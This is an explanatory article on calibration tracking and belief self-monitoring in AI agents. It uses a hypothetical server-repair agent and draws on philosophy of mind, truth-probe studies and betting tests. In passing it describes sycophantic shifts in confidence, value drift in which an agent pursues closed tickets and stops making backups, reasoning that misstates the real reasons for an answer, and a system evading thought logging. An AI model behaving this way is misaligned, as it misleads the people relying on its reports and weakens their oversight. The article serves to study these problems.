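# Calibration tracking and belief self-monitoring in AI agents

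## What calibration tracking and belief self-monitoring involve

Calibration tracking means recording how confident an AI agent is in its work and comparing that confidence with how the work turns out. Belief self-monitoring is broader. The agent also records what it takes to be true, and either the agent or a program monitoring it checks whether its beliefs and values have shifted without good reason.

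Statisticians were measuring the calibration of weather forecasters long before AI agents existed. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Work on agents is recent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 papers on the uncertainty of language models and found almost nothing about agents before 2024. Developers also seldom publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases and found results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none on calibration.

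### The agent and where it holds information

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text should come next. An agent uses such a model to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. In each round of the loop, the model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the result is added to the text that the model works from in the next round. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents more broadly, as any system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy in pursuit of a goal, whether or not it contains a language model.

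Suppose an agent repairs software for a small company. Before each repair, it states its chance of success, say 80%. Then it reads logs, edits code and runs tests until it finishes or gives up. It also looks after the company's servers and keeps notes on which database runs where, which machine crashed last month and why. Real systems come close to this. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent handles tens of thousands of incident investigations a week and keeps its notes in plain text files that it reads and writes itself, as sanchitmehta explained in *The Agent that investigates itself* (2026). One file summarises a service, and another lists the ways it has failed before.

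The repair agent can hold information in its model's weights, in its context and in an external store. Weights are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed after training, so they hold nothing about later events, as the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) points out. They are also hard to inspect because their knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), and nobody can look up the entry for a particular database.

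The context is the text the model has before it when it produces its next output: its instructions, the fault report, and the logs it has opened so far. One model can work on thousands of faults at once, each with a separate context. An instance is a model together with one particular context. Two instances of the same model may disagree about the same server because only one of them has the logs. The largest contexts now hold millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but Anthropic describes how recall from the context gets worse as it fills up. A context is lost when the run ends unless something saves it.

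That is why agents use an external store, which can be a database or a folder of files. People can read it, easily correct a single entry, and trace each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and what the agent derived it from. A store that keeps claims with their probabilities and sources is called a belief store. An entry can't affect the model's output until it enters the context, and even then it may not. Models often ignore text in their context when it conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein recounts in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026).

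One agent can hold several answers to a simple question. Suppose someone asks which network port the company's customer database uses. Based on its weights, the agent would most likely answer 5432, the usual default for that kind of database. A note from March lists 6432, and the configuration file the agent opened a minute ago lists 5433.

### Belief, credence, stated confidence and outcome

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines believing something as regarding it as true, which typically disposes the believer to act as if it were true. A belief need not be in mind to count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only a few of an adult's many beliefs are in mind at any one time. For a machine, a belief is a state in which it takes something to be true and acts accordingly. An agent that writes "5433" in its report and then tries to connect on port 5432 meets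 only half of that definition, because it doesn't act on what it reported. Philosophers dispute whether language models have such states.

Belief can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, a distinction central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*. The repair agent might simply believe that a server runs Linux, and be more confident that the disk is failing than that the memory is. A degree of belief is also called a credence, as in Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*. Credences range from 0 to 1. Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* assigns 1 to a claim that cannot be false, such as "all bachelors are unmarried".

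Stated confidence is the probability that the agent reports, which may not match any credence the agent has. A language model also computes a probability for every piece of text it might produce next, and these internal probabilities can differ from the confidence it states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either can be well calibrated when the other is not. A person reading the agent's report usually sees only the stated confidence.

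The outcome is recorded as 1 if the claim was true or the task succeeded, and 0 if not. Which outcome to record depends on what the confidence is about. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent attaches a number from 0 to 100 to every action it takes. This number is the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far, rather than the probability that the action is correct. Many different actions can lead to a working repair, so "the correct step" has no clear meaning.

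The other choice is who marks the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, partly on a simulated customer-service desk. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, the agents' calibration looked noticeably better, because an agent that confidently solves a task is scored as overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Lax marking would make the repair agent look better than it is, for example if the company's tests passed a broken repair.

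### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is how often the agent succeeds or is right. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds or is right. If c is the stated confidence and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for a success or a correct answer, a calibrated agent satisfies Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that it uses. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall.

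A forecaster can be accurate but badly calibrated. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* entry compares two people answering two-way questions. Person A is right 60% of the time and is 60% confident each time. Person B is right 90% of the time and is 99% confident. B is the better person to ask for an answer, but B is wrong ten times as often as 99% confidence implies, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on that confidence to place bets.

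A forecaster can also be calibrated but uninformative. Lin and colleagues give the standard example of a forecaster who always states the overall success rate. If the repair agent fixes 70% of faults and states 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help identify which repairs need a second look. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong.

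Here are three invented versions of the repair agent. Each attempts the same 100 repairs and succeeds at the same 70.

| Version | Stated confidence | Successes | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all 100 | 70 | Perfect | None |
| Sorted | 90% on 60 repairs, 40% on the other 40 | 54 and 16 | Perfect | Good |
| Inflated | 99% on the same 60, 90% on the other 40 | 54 and 16 | About 25 points too high | As good as Sorted |

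Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real systems. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models that judged their own progress on physical tasks were generally overconfident, but their confidence still helped distinguish right judgments from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right judgment had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one between 53% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of judgment, where chance would give 50%. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination on a set of general-assistant tasks did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

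### Accepting, checking or taking over

These distinctions matter because a person or program has to decide what to do with the agent's work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who needs a fault in a login service repaired. Before giving the job to a coding agent, she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%. A second agent estimates 78% halfway through, and a third estimates 92% after reviewing the finished repair, but the repair fails. This failure alone is weak evidence of miscalibration, because repairs given a perfectly calibrated 92% chance of success still fail 8% of the time. Only a record of many forecasts and outcomes can show miscalibration, which the study goes on to find over 100 tasks.

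If the engineer could rely on the confidence figures, she could accept high-confidence repairs automatically and send the rest to human reviewers. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and always catches a bad repair, while a bad repair that slips through wastes two hours. Reviewing saves time on average when the chance of failure is above 12.5%, so she should accept any repair with a stated confidence above 87.5%.

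With the Flat version she reviews everything, which takes 25 hours. With Sorted she accepts 60 repairs, of which 6 turn out bad, and reviews the other 40, for a total of 22 hours. With Inflated she accepts everything and loses 60 hours to 30 bad repairs. Miscalibration does far more damage here than poor discrimination, but it is also easier to fix, because anyone with the track record can relabel Inflated's 99% as 90% and its 90% as 40%. Relabeling wouldn't help Flat. When errors do more harm, poor discrimination starts to matter too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes a case where a model with well-calibrated confidence is wrong 25% of the time and has to discard more than half of its correct answers to get its errors down to 5%.

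How good the figures need to be also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but Rabanser and colleagues judge that the same agent may be unacceptable running unattended. A score at the end of a run comes too late to prevent the agent from deleting a database, so Lin and colleagues want an estimate during the run, while the agent can still ask for help, change its plan or stop.

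### Three jobs that can fail separately

All of that concerns comparing confidence with outcomes. The other two tasks are representing beliefs, so that the agent and its overseers can find out what it believes, and checking that its beliefs and values stay stable. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

An agent's record of beliefs can be wrong even when its calibration is good. Suppose the repair agent's notes give version 14 for a database that the company upgraded in June. The notes haven't changed, so a check for unexplained changes finds nothing. The outdated note causes some repairs to fail, but if the agent states 70% confidence and 70% of all its repairs succeed, it is still perfectly calibrated. sanchitmehta calls staleness an unsolved problem for Microsoft's agent. Old entries become misleading as services change, or two sessions write conflicting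 lessons into the same file. The team relies on timestamps and on notes that mark an entry as out of date.

An agent can also have correct notes about its servers, and beliefs that haven't shifted, but still be overconfident, stating 95% confidence in its repairs while fixing 60% of faults. Checking the notes won't reveal this because they describe the servers, not the agent's skill at repairing them. A stability check won't reveal it either, since an agent can be overconfident by the same 35 points every month for a year.

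Stability fails when an agent's beliefs or values drift, meaning that they change without new evidence or an authorised decision to explain the change. For example, a manager insists that the network caused last week's crash, and the agent rewrites its note to agree without looking at any new logs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that training on human approval can make models adjust their confidence to suit the user's opinion. If the manager happens to be right, the note will be true and the next repair will work, so the only sign of drift will be that the agent had no new evidence for the change.

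Drift in values can be even harder to detect through the other two jobs. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while it pursues goals that its user does not share. For example, the repair agent might come to treat closing tickets as the whole point of its work and stop making backups first. Its notes on the servers could still be accurate, and when it states 90% confidence that tickets will close, 90% of them could still close.

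## Deciding what counts as a machine's belief

Anyone who checks whether the repair agent's beliefs have drifted assumes that it has beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and their disagreement affects what an engineer should measure. Suppose again that the agent reports port 5433 and then tries to connect on 5432. Some philosophers would infer its beliefs from what it does in many situations, and others would examine the activity inside the model. Sceptics think the agent has no beliefs and has only produced a sentence and a command, both of which the engineer can check against the server.

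### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and a single goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on.

McCarthy meant the thermostat example partly as a provocation. On his account, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is therefore legitimate but hardly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so.

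Time-sharing systems, which divided one large computer among many users, are a better example. If a user complains that the system won't run his program, a technician might guess that the system believes he has just had a turn or has used up his quota. The technician can test these guesses while knowing little about the code. An engineer today also attributes a belief to a machine when she says that the repair agent "thinks the database is still on version 14".

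McCarthy noted that machines rarely had beliefs about their own beliefs, which a program would need to work out what it didn't know and where to find it. The heating system in his house, for example, had none. The upstairs was too hot because a stuck valve kept the hot water from shutting off on command, and no part of the system detected the failure. McCarthy wanted a system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and report any failures. Some operating systems of the time did have a simple form of introspection, computing a checksum of their own code every few minutes to verify that no fault had changed it.

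The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that any theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. In his view, beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and a thermostat's states can't be any of these.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks thermostats and people believe things in the same sense. It is a weaker objection to McCarthy's point about usefulness, since the technician finds the fault either way. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the dispute by using a broader category. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and aims at a target, and Chalmers counts such states as "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind.

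### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In what Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", an interpreter assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the stranger, including what goes on inside the head.

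Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied this view to language models. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), they propose that an instance of a model tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also wants to achieve the goals given in its prompt. On this view, the instance has those desires if that simple description predicts what it does.

An engineer who accepts this view should record the agent's behaviour in many settings. If the agent believes that the port is 5433, it should connect on 5433, write 5433 into the configuration of a new service, and object when a colleague's script uses 5432. She could use some of these cases to decide which belief to ascribe to the agent, then check how well that belief predicts its behaviour in the rest.

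Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same act. An agent that tries to connect on port 5432 may believe that the port is right, or it may believe that the port is wrong and want to confirm that the connection fails. McCarthy compared the problem to solving a cryptogram. A very short coded message may have two solutions, but a longer one almost never does, so observing more behaviour should narrow down the agent's possible beliefs. But a cryptogram uses one code throughout, and an agent whose answers vary with the wording of the question may not be that consistent.

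### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that stands for some way the world could be and helps to cause what the system does, so a pattern in behaviour is not enough. Fred Dretske required the state to carry information. He defined this strictly: a state s carries the information that p only if Pr(p | s) = 1 under suitable background conditions. Other philosophers require only that s make p more probable. Jerry Fodor required the state to have causal powers as well.

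In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain how researchers can test for both. Their main example is an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Li's team then trained probes, small separate classifiers, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares held a black disc, a white disc or no disc. The probes had an error rate of only 1.7%.

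That result alone doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board. A probe could in principle recover the moves from the activity and work out the position by applying the rules itself. So researchers edited the activity to change the colour of a square. The model then produced moves that were legal on the edited board, which suggests that it uses the information the probes found.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. An engineer could look for such an error when the repair agent connects on the wrong port. She could check whether its internal activity also encodes the wrong port, then correct that activity and see whether the agent connects on the right one. If both are true, the agent probably misrepresented the port. If the activity already encoded the right port, the error arose between the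 representation and the command.

Even a state that passes these tests may not be a belief. Chalmers points out that a system can represent the same event as something that has happened, as a goal, or as a supposition. For example, an agent may represent "the backups are gone" because it is reporting a loss, which is welcome, or because it is planning one, which is alarming.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They leave open whether models act on these representations consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. Their evidence from games is suggestive but not decisive. They also allow that systems can meet the conditions for representation to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly, while a language model meets them much better.

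### The view that a model only predicts text

Murray Shanahan defended a more deflationary view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). If someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, it answers "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argued that the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a huge body of text. A model on its own can't check its answer against the world, so he was reluctant to say that it knows or believes anything.

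Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, an agent that writes "I am 80% sure" hasn't asserted anything.

The usual reply to the deflationary view is that a training goal doesn't determine how a model meets it. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "developers trained it to predict text" to "all it does is predict text" the "redescription fallacy". The Othello model, for example, learned to predict moves well partly by tracking the board. Similarly, natural selection favored leaving offspring, but it doesn't follow that people merely reproduce and have no beliefs. Developers also train most models further after the prediction stage, often rewarding true answers.

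This reply removes one argument against machine beliefs but gives no argument for them. Whether a particular model tracks the world has to be tested by experiment.

Shanahan's argument also applies less strongly to an agent than to a bare model. He allowed that talk of belief becomes more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system that can get information from the world and revise its claims. The repair agent is such a system, since it gets an error message when it uses the wrong port and can then try another.

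### Whether belief requires the concept of belief

Davidson set a much higher standard than most interpretationists. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief, which means understanding that what it believes may differ from what is so. He illustrated this with surprise. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he realises his earlier belief was false. Davidson thought this understanding required language, so on his view neither dogs nor thermostats have beliefs.

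If Davidson was right, a machine needs some capacity for self-monitoring to have any beliefs, so an agent that couldn't distinguish its own records from the facts would have no beliefs to monitor. A machine couldn't have beliefs first and acquire beliefs about them later, as McCarthy supposed it could.

It is hard to tell whether an agent has the concept of false belief. The way it handles a particular error would be better evidence than its ability to compare forecasts with outcomes, which a spreadsheet can also do, or to talk fluently about mistakes, which it could have learned from its training text. Suppose its note from March lists port 6432, but the configuration file lists 5433. Either the company has changed the port since March or the note was always wrong. An agent that understands false belief should try to find out which is true instead of just overwriting the note. If the note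 was always wrong, the agent should recheck the repairs that relied on it and trust other notes from the same source less.

Many philosophers reject Davidson's requirement because it also denies beliefs to very young children. A toddler who looks for a toy in a box seems to believe the toy is there, long before she can explain that someone else is mistaken about it. The test is worth running on an agent even if Davidson was wrong, because an agent that can't tell a changed fact from an old mistake will keep relying on bad sources.

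### Calibrated figures without credences

Researchers often write that a language model is, say, 80% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024) make three claims about such statements in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean statements about a model's confidence literally, as descriptions of its credences, and not only as a way of saying that they can extract useful probabilities from it. Many of these researchers say they want honest models, which report their own internal state faithfully. Some also warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, a warning that would be pointless if they wanted only calibrated figures.

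Imitation could easily mislead the company that runs the repair agent. Suppose the agent learned from thousands of old tickets in which engineers gave disk faults a 70% chance of repair. It could repeat 70% for every disk fault without assessing its own ability, and if it happened to fix 70% of them, its calibration on disk faults would look perfect. The engineer could test for imitation by taking away some of the agent's tools. An agent that assesses its own chances should then lower its figure, but an imitator would probably keep saying 70%, unless the old tickets also showed engineers adjusting for missing tools.

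Keeling and Street make the metaphysical claim that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A model that navigates a simulated space by text commands and can then describe the layout may have credences about where things are, or it may just exploit patterns in language. Probes can predict better than chance from a model's activity whether a statement is true, so the activity contains information about truth. But this doesn't show that the model has credences, because a probe could succeed in the same way if the model had desires that happened to match the truth.

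Their epistemic claim is that the usual measurements may be unreliable even if credences exist. One common method is to ask a question many times and count the answers. The counts depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest answers. If x<sub>k</sub> is the model's raw score for answer k and T is the temperature, the probability of that answer is

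p<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>x<sub>k</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>x<sub>i</sub>/T</sup>.

Suppose there are two possible answers and one scores one point higher. The model gives that answer 62% of the time at a temperature (T) of 2, 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, because the user has changed only a setting. Keeling and Street suggest using T = 1, the usual value in training, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

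Another problem with reading the probabilities directly is that a model assigns them to words, while a credence is about a claim. Suppose the engineer asks whether the database uses port 5433. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, equivalents such as "Sure" 10%, "No" and its equivalents 20%, "Probably" 12%, and irrelevant words the remaining 8%. The model's credence is 50% if she counts only "Yes", 60% if she also counts its equivalents, and 75% (60/80) if she considers only the yes and no answers. All three methods leave out "Probably", which also expresses a degree of belief. Rewording the question as "Is it true that the database uses port 5433?" could change all of these figures.

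### Answers that change with the wording

Rewording a question shouldn't change what someone believes about the answer, but it often changes a model's answer. Millière and Buckner therefore regard this instability as a challenge to the idea that models have stable belief-like states.

Chalmers considers the objection one topic at a time. If a model gives the same answer however the question is worded, that suggests it has a belief, whether true or false. When the answer depends on the wording, the model seems to make different judgments on different occasions and to have no stable belief. People can be in a similar state, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". For example, if a manager insists that all her staff are equally reliable but always double-checks the work of the youngest, it is hard to say whether she believes they are.

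An engineer can measure this kind of stability by asking the repair agent for the port in 20 different wordings, with the same logs in its context each time. If the answers split between 5432 and 5433, the agent has no settled view, and high confidence in any one answer would mislead her. She has to keep the context fixed because the agent could reasonably change its answer after seeing new evidence, such as the configuration file.

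### Model, instance or persona

Before the engineer can call a set of answers inconsistent, she has to decide whether they come from the same believer. When two instances report different ports, the model is inconsistent if the beliefs belong to the model. If each instance has its own beliefs, the two merely disagree, like colleagues who have read different logs.

In separate work that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, Chalmers rejects the model itself as the believer because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip can serve many conversations at once. Chalmers prefers what he calls the thread, which continues through a conversation even if the provider switches models partway.

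Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models brings in a new mind. As a model produces text, it stores intermediate results for each earlier token and uses them to choose the next. In Llama 3 70B, which is smaller than today's leading models, predicting the next token at token 101 involves 64,000 such links to earlier positions. Some of this stored information resembles a plan. When researchers gave Claude a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming line, a feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude started writing the new line. If another model took over after two words, it would have those words but not the stored plan, and it might end the line with "habit".

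The same could happen if the company switched the repair agent to a new model in the middle of a job. The transcript and notes would carry over, but a plan that the old model hadn't written down could be lost. The old model's calibration record would also be weak evidence about the new one.

Personas, the stable characters that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant, make the question harder. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues on a direction in a model's activity that separates claims the model represents as true from those it represents as false. The direction depended on the persona, so a probe that seems to reveal what the model takes to be true may reveal only what its current persona takes to be true.

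Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation that leads the open model Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being. They edited the stored activity from its earlier replies without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model". They take seriously the possibility that each persona is a separate mind, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which it appears. Ordinary role-play seems shallower, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing a historical figure keeps its representations of what is true largely intact.

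*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the believer is a character, distinct from the model, that emerges within a conversation and is sustained by the user together with one or more models. Jonathan Birch, by contrast, thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion.

These views differ on what drift is. If the repair agent's claims change because its persona has changed, one view implies that a single believer has changed its mind without evidence, and another that a different believer has replaced it. The company would want to detect the change in either case. The dispute matters less for calibration, because a single instance may complete only one repair, so a track record has to combine results from many instances anyway.

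### Thought logging

If an agent has beliefs, the most direct way to monitor them would be to read them from its internal workings. Chalmers calls this thought logging. A thought logger would take the full computational details of an AI system, perhaps with some facts about its environment, and produce a running list of its beliefs, goals and credences. Chalmers's sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

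A log for the repair agent might record a credence of 60% that replacing the disk will restore the login service. If the agent's report gave 90%, the engineer could see that it didn't match the log without waiting to find out whether the replacement worked.

A complete log of a machine's beliefs might never end. Anyone who believes that the disk is failing arguably also believes that either the disk is failing or the Moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the Moon. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones. A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief with a particular content.

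Each method that Chalmers reviewed only partly identifies what a model believes. Researchers can locate and edit a single fact, for example so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then advises people to fly to Rome to see it, but doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Probes need a list of claims in advance, and training the probes requires knowing which of those claims are true. Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list. In one study, a sparse autoencoder broke Claude 3 Sonnet's activity down into 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. But these features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole claims, so an engineer who saw that "delete" and "backups" were both active wouldn't know whether the agent meant to delete the backups or avoid deleting them.

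Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, but it can misstate the real reasons for an answer or leave out important ones. Chalmers expected thought logging to take decades to develop and warned that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

### What can be scored without beliefs

An engineer can check much of an agent's work without settling whether it has beliefs. An outdated note about a database is false whether or not the agent believes it, and the engineer can compare the agent's stated probabilities that its repairs will work with how often they do. Meteorologists score forecasts from numerical weather models in the same way, without attributing beliefs to the models.

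This is compatible even with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. If the agent's words have no meaning of their own, the company can give them one by deciding that the number in a certain field of the report counts as a forecast that the repair will pass its tests, much as people decided what the marks on a thermometer stand for.

However, the engineer would have to give up asking whether the agent is sincere. If the agent has no credences, it can state an inaccurate confidence of 80%, but it can't misreport what it really thinks. She would also have to look for drift in what the agent stores, says and does, and check whether new evidence explains the changes.

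## Testing whether answers and actions reflect one belief

When an agent reports one port but connects on another, researchers can't tell from that mismatch alone whether the agent failed to act on its belief or had no settled belief. They therefore look for a belief in the model's internal activity, or test whether one belief can explain many of its answers and actions.

### Four criteria for an internal belief

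An economist can find out whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which marks a sentence as true, false or likely to some degree and helps determine the model's output. The better this representation meets four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), the more reasonable it is to call it a belief.

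Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right about things the model should know, such as that Paris is in France. If they weren't, they couldn't help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can only check the tags against settled facts, which share properties other than truth. Most are easy to verify online, for example, and most Westerners accept them. A probe that detects one of those properties will look as accurate as one that detects truth.

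Coherence means that the tags are logically consistent with each other. A model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherent tags could still track something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe or what is true in some fictional world.

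Uniformity means that one method of reading the tags works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, an engineer couldn't use a probe trained on known facts to learn what the model believes about an open question. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity partly as a practical requirement, because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody knows how to read. Uniformity isn't enough either, because a model might encode a sentence's familiarity, rather than its truth, in the same way for every subject.

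Use means that the model relies on the tags to produce its output. Suppose it is raining, and a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. Researchers could edit its activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is tagged as false. If the model then picks the newspaper, it was probably using the tag. But models also use many representations that aren't beliefs. For example, if researchers edit the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are", which is only a change in grammar.

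### What truth probes detect

Early probes show the risk of relying on accuracy alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true from false statements, with impressive results, but their data contained no negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

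Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failure more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with the small Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success only required doing better than chance, which is a low bar.

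The result also depends on which layer of the model the probe reads. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes classified almost all negated sentences incorrectly, labeling true ones false and false ones true. In the middle layers, they classified both negated and non-negated sentences well. The early layers seem not to separate whether a sentence is true from whether it contains a "not".

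Probes did worse when the model had to work something out. In one task, statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" were followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists ranked a true statement above a false one in only 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 82%, so the model's activity did contain the information, but in a form the two-city probe couldn't detect. Poulis and colleagues tested only small models and simple linear probes, but their result suggests that a probe trained on facts like port numbers may not reliably show whether an agent believes its repair will work.

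Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity more broadly on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert, ranking only about 55% of pairs correctly. An engineer therefore could not rely on them to tell whether the repair agent is just telling her manager what he wants to hear.

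When the researchers trained one probe on every kind of truth and lie together, it worked on all of them, so the model does contain a general signal of truth. They then tested whether the model uses the signals by pushing its activity along the directions the probes had found. This made the model favour correct answers more when the direction was specific to one kind of truth, but slightly less when it was the general direction. The general signal therefore does poorly on use, even though it best meets the uniformity criterion.

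Probes have other weaknesses. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises training them on labels that record what is true, since the model may not know it. A probe may also respond to how plausible a sentence sounds, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) does not rule this out for its own probes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that probe readings can reverse during a conversation. On coherence, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal representations seldom obey the laws of probability exactly, and recommends measuring how far they depart from them.

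### What an agent that says 60% should accept

Behavioural tests don't require access to a model's internal activity, so they also work on closed commercial models. Suppose the repair agent reports a 60% chance that a disk is failing. The engineer offers it a bet in which it gains r points if the disk is failing and loses 1 point if it isn't. On average the agent gains 0.6r − 0.4 points, so it should accept whenever r is above 2/3. In general, to maximize its average score, an agent with credence p should accept when p > 1/(r + 1).

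She can pose the same problem by telling the agent how bad each error is. Suppose leaving a failing disk in place is r times as bad as replacing a healthy one. Leaving the disk then has an expected loss of 0.6r, and replacing it has one of 0.4. The agent should again replace the disk when r is above 2/3.

| r | Bet | Error-cost instruction | Minimum credence for acting | What an agent at 60% should do |
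|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gain 4 or lose 1 | A missed failure costs 4 times a needless replacement | 20% | Accept the bet; replace the disk |
| 2 | Gain 2 or lose 1 | A missed failure costs twice as much | 33.3% | Accept; replace |
| 1 | Gain 1 or lose 1 | Both errors cost the same | 50% | Accept; replace |
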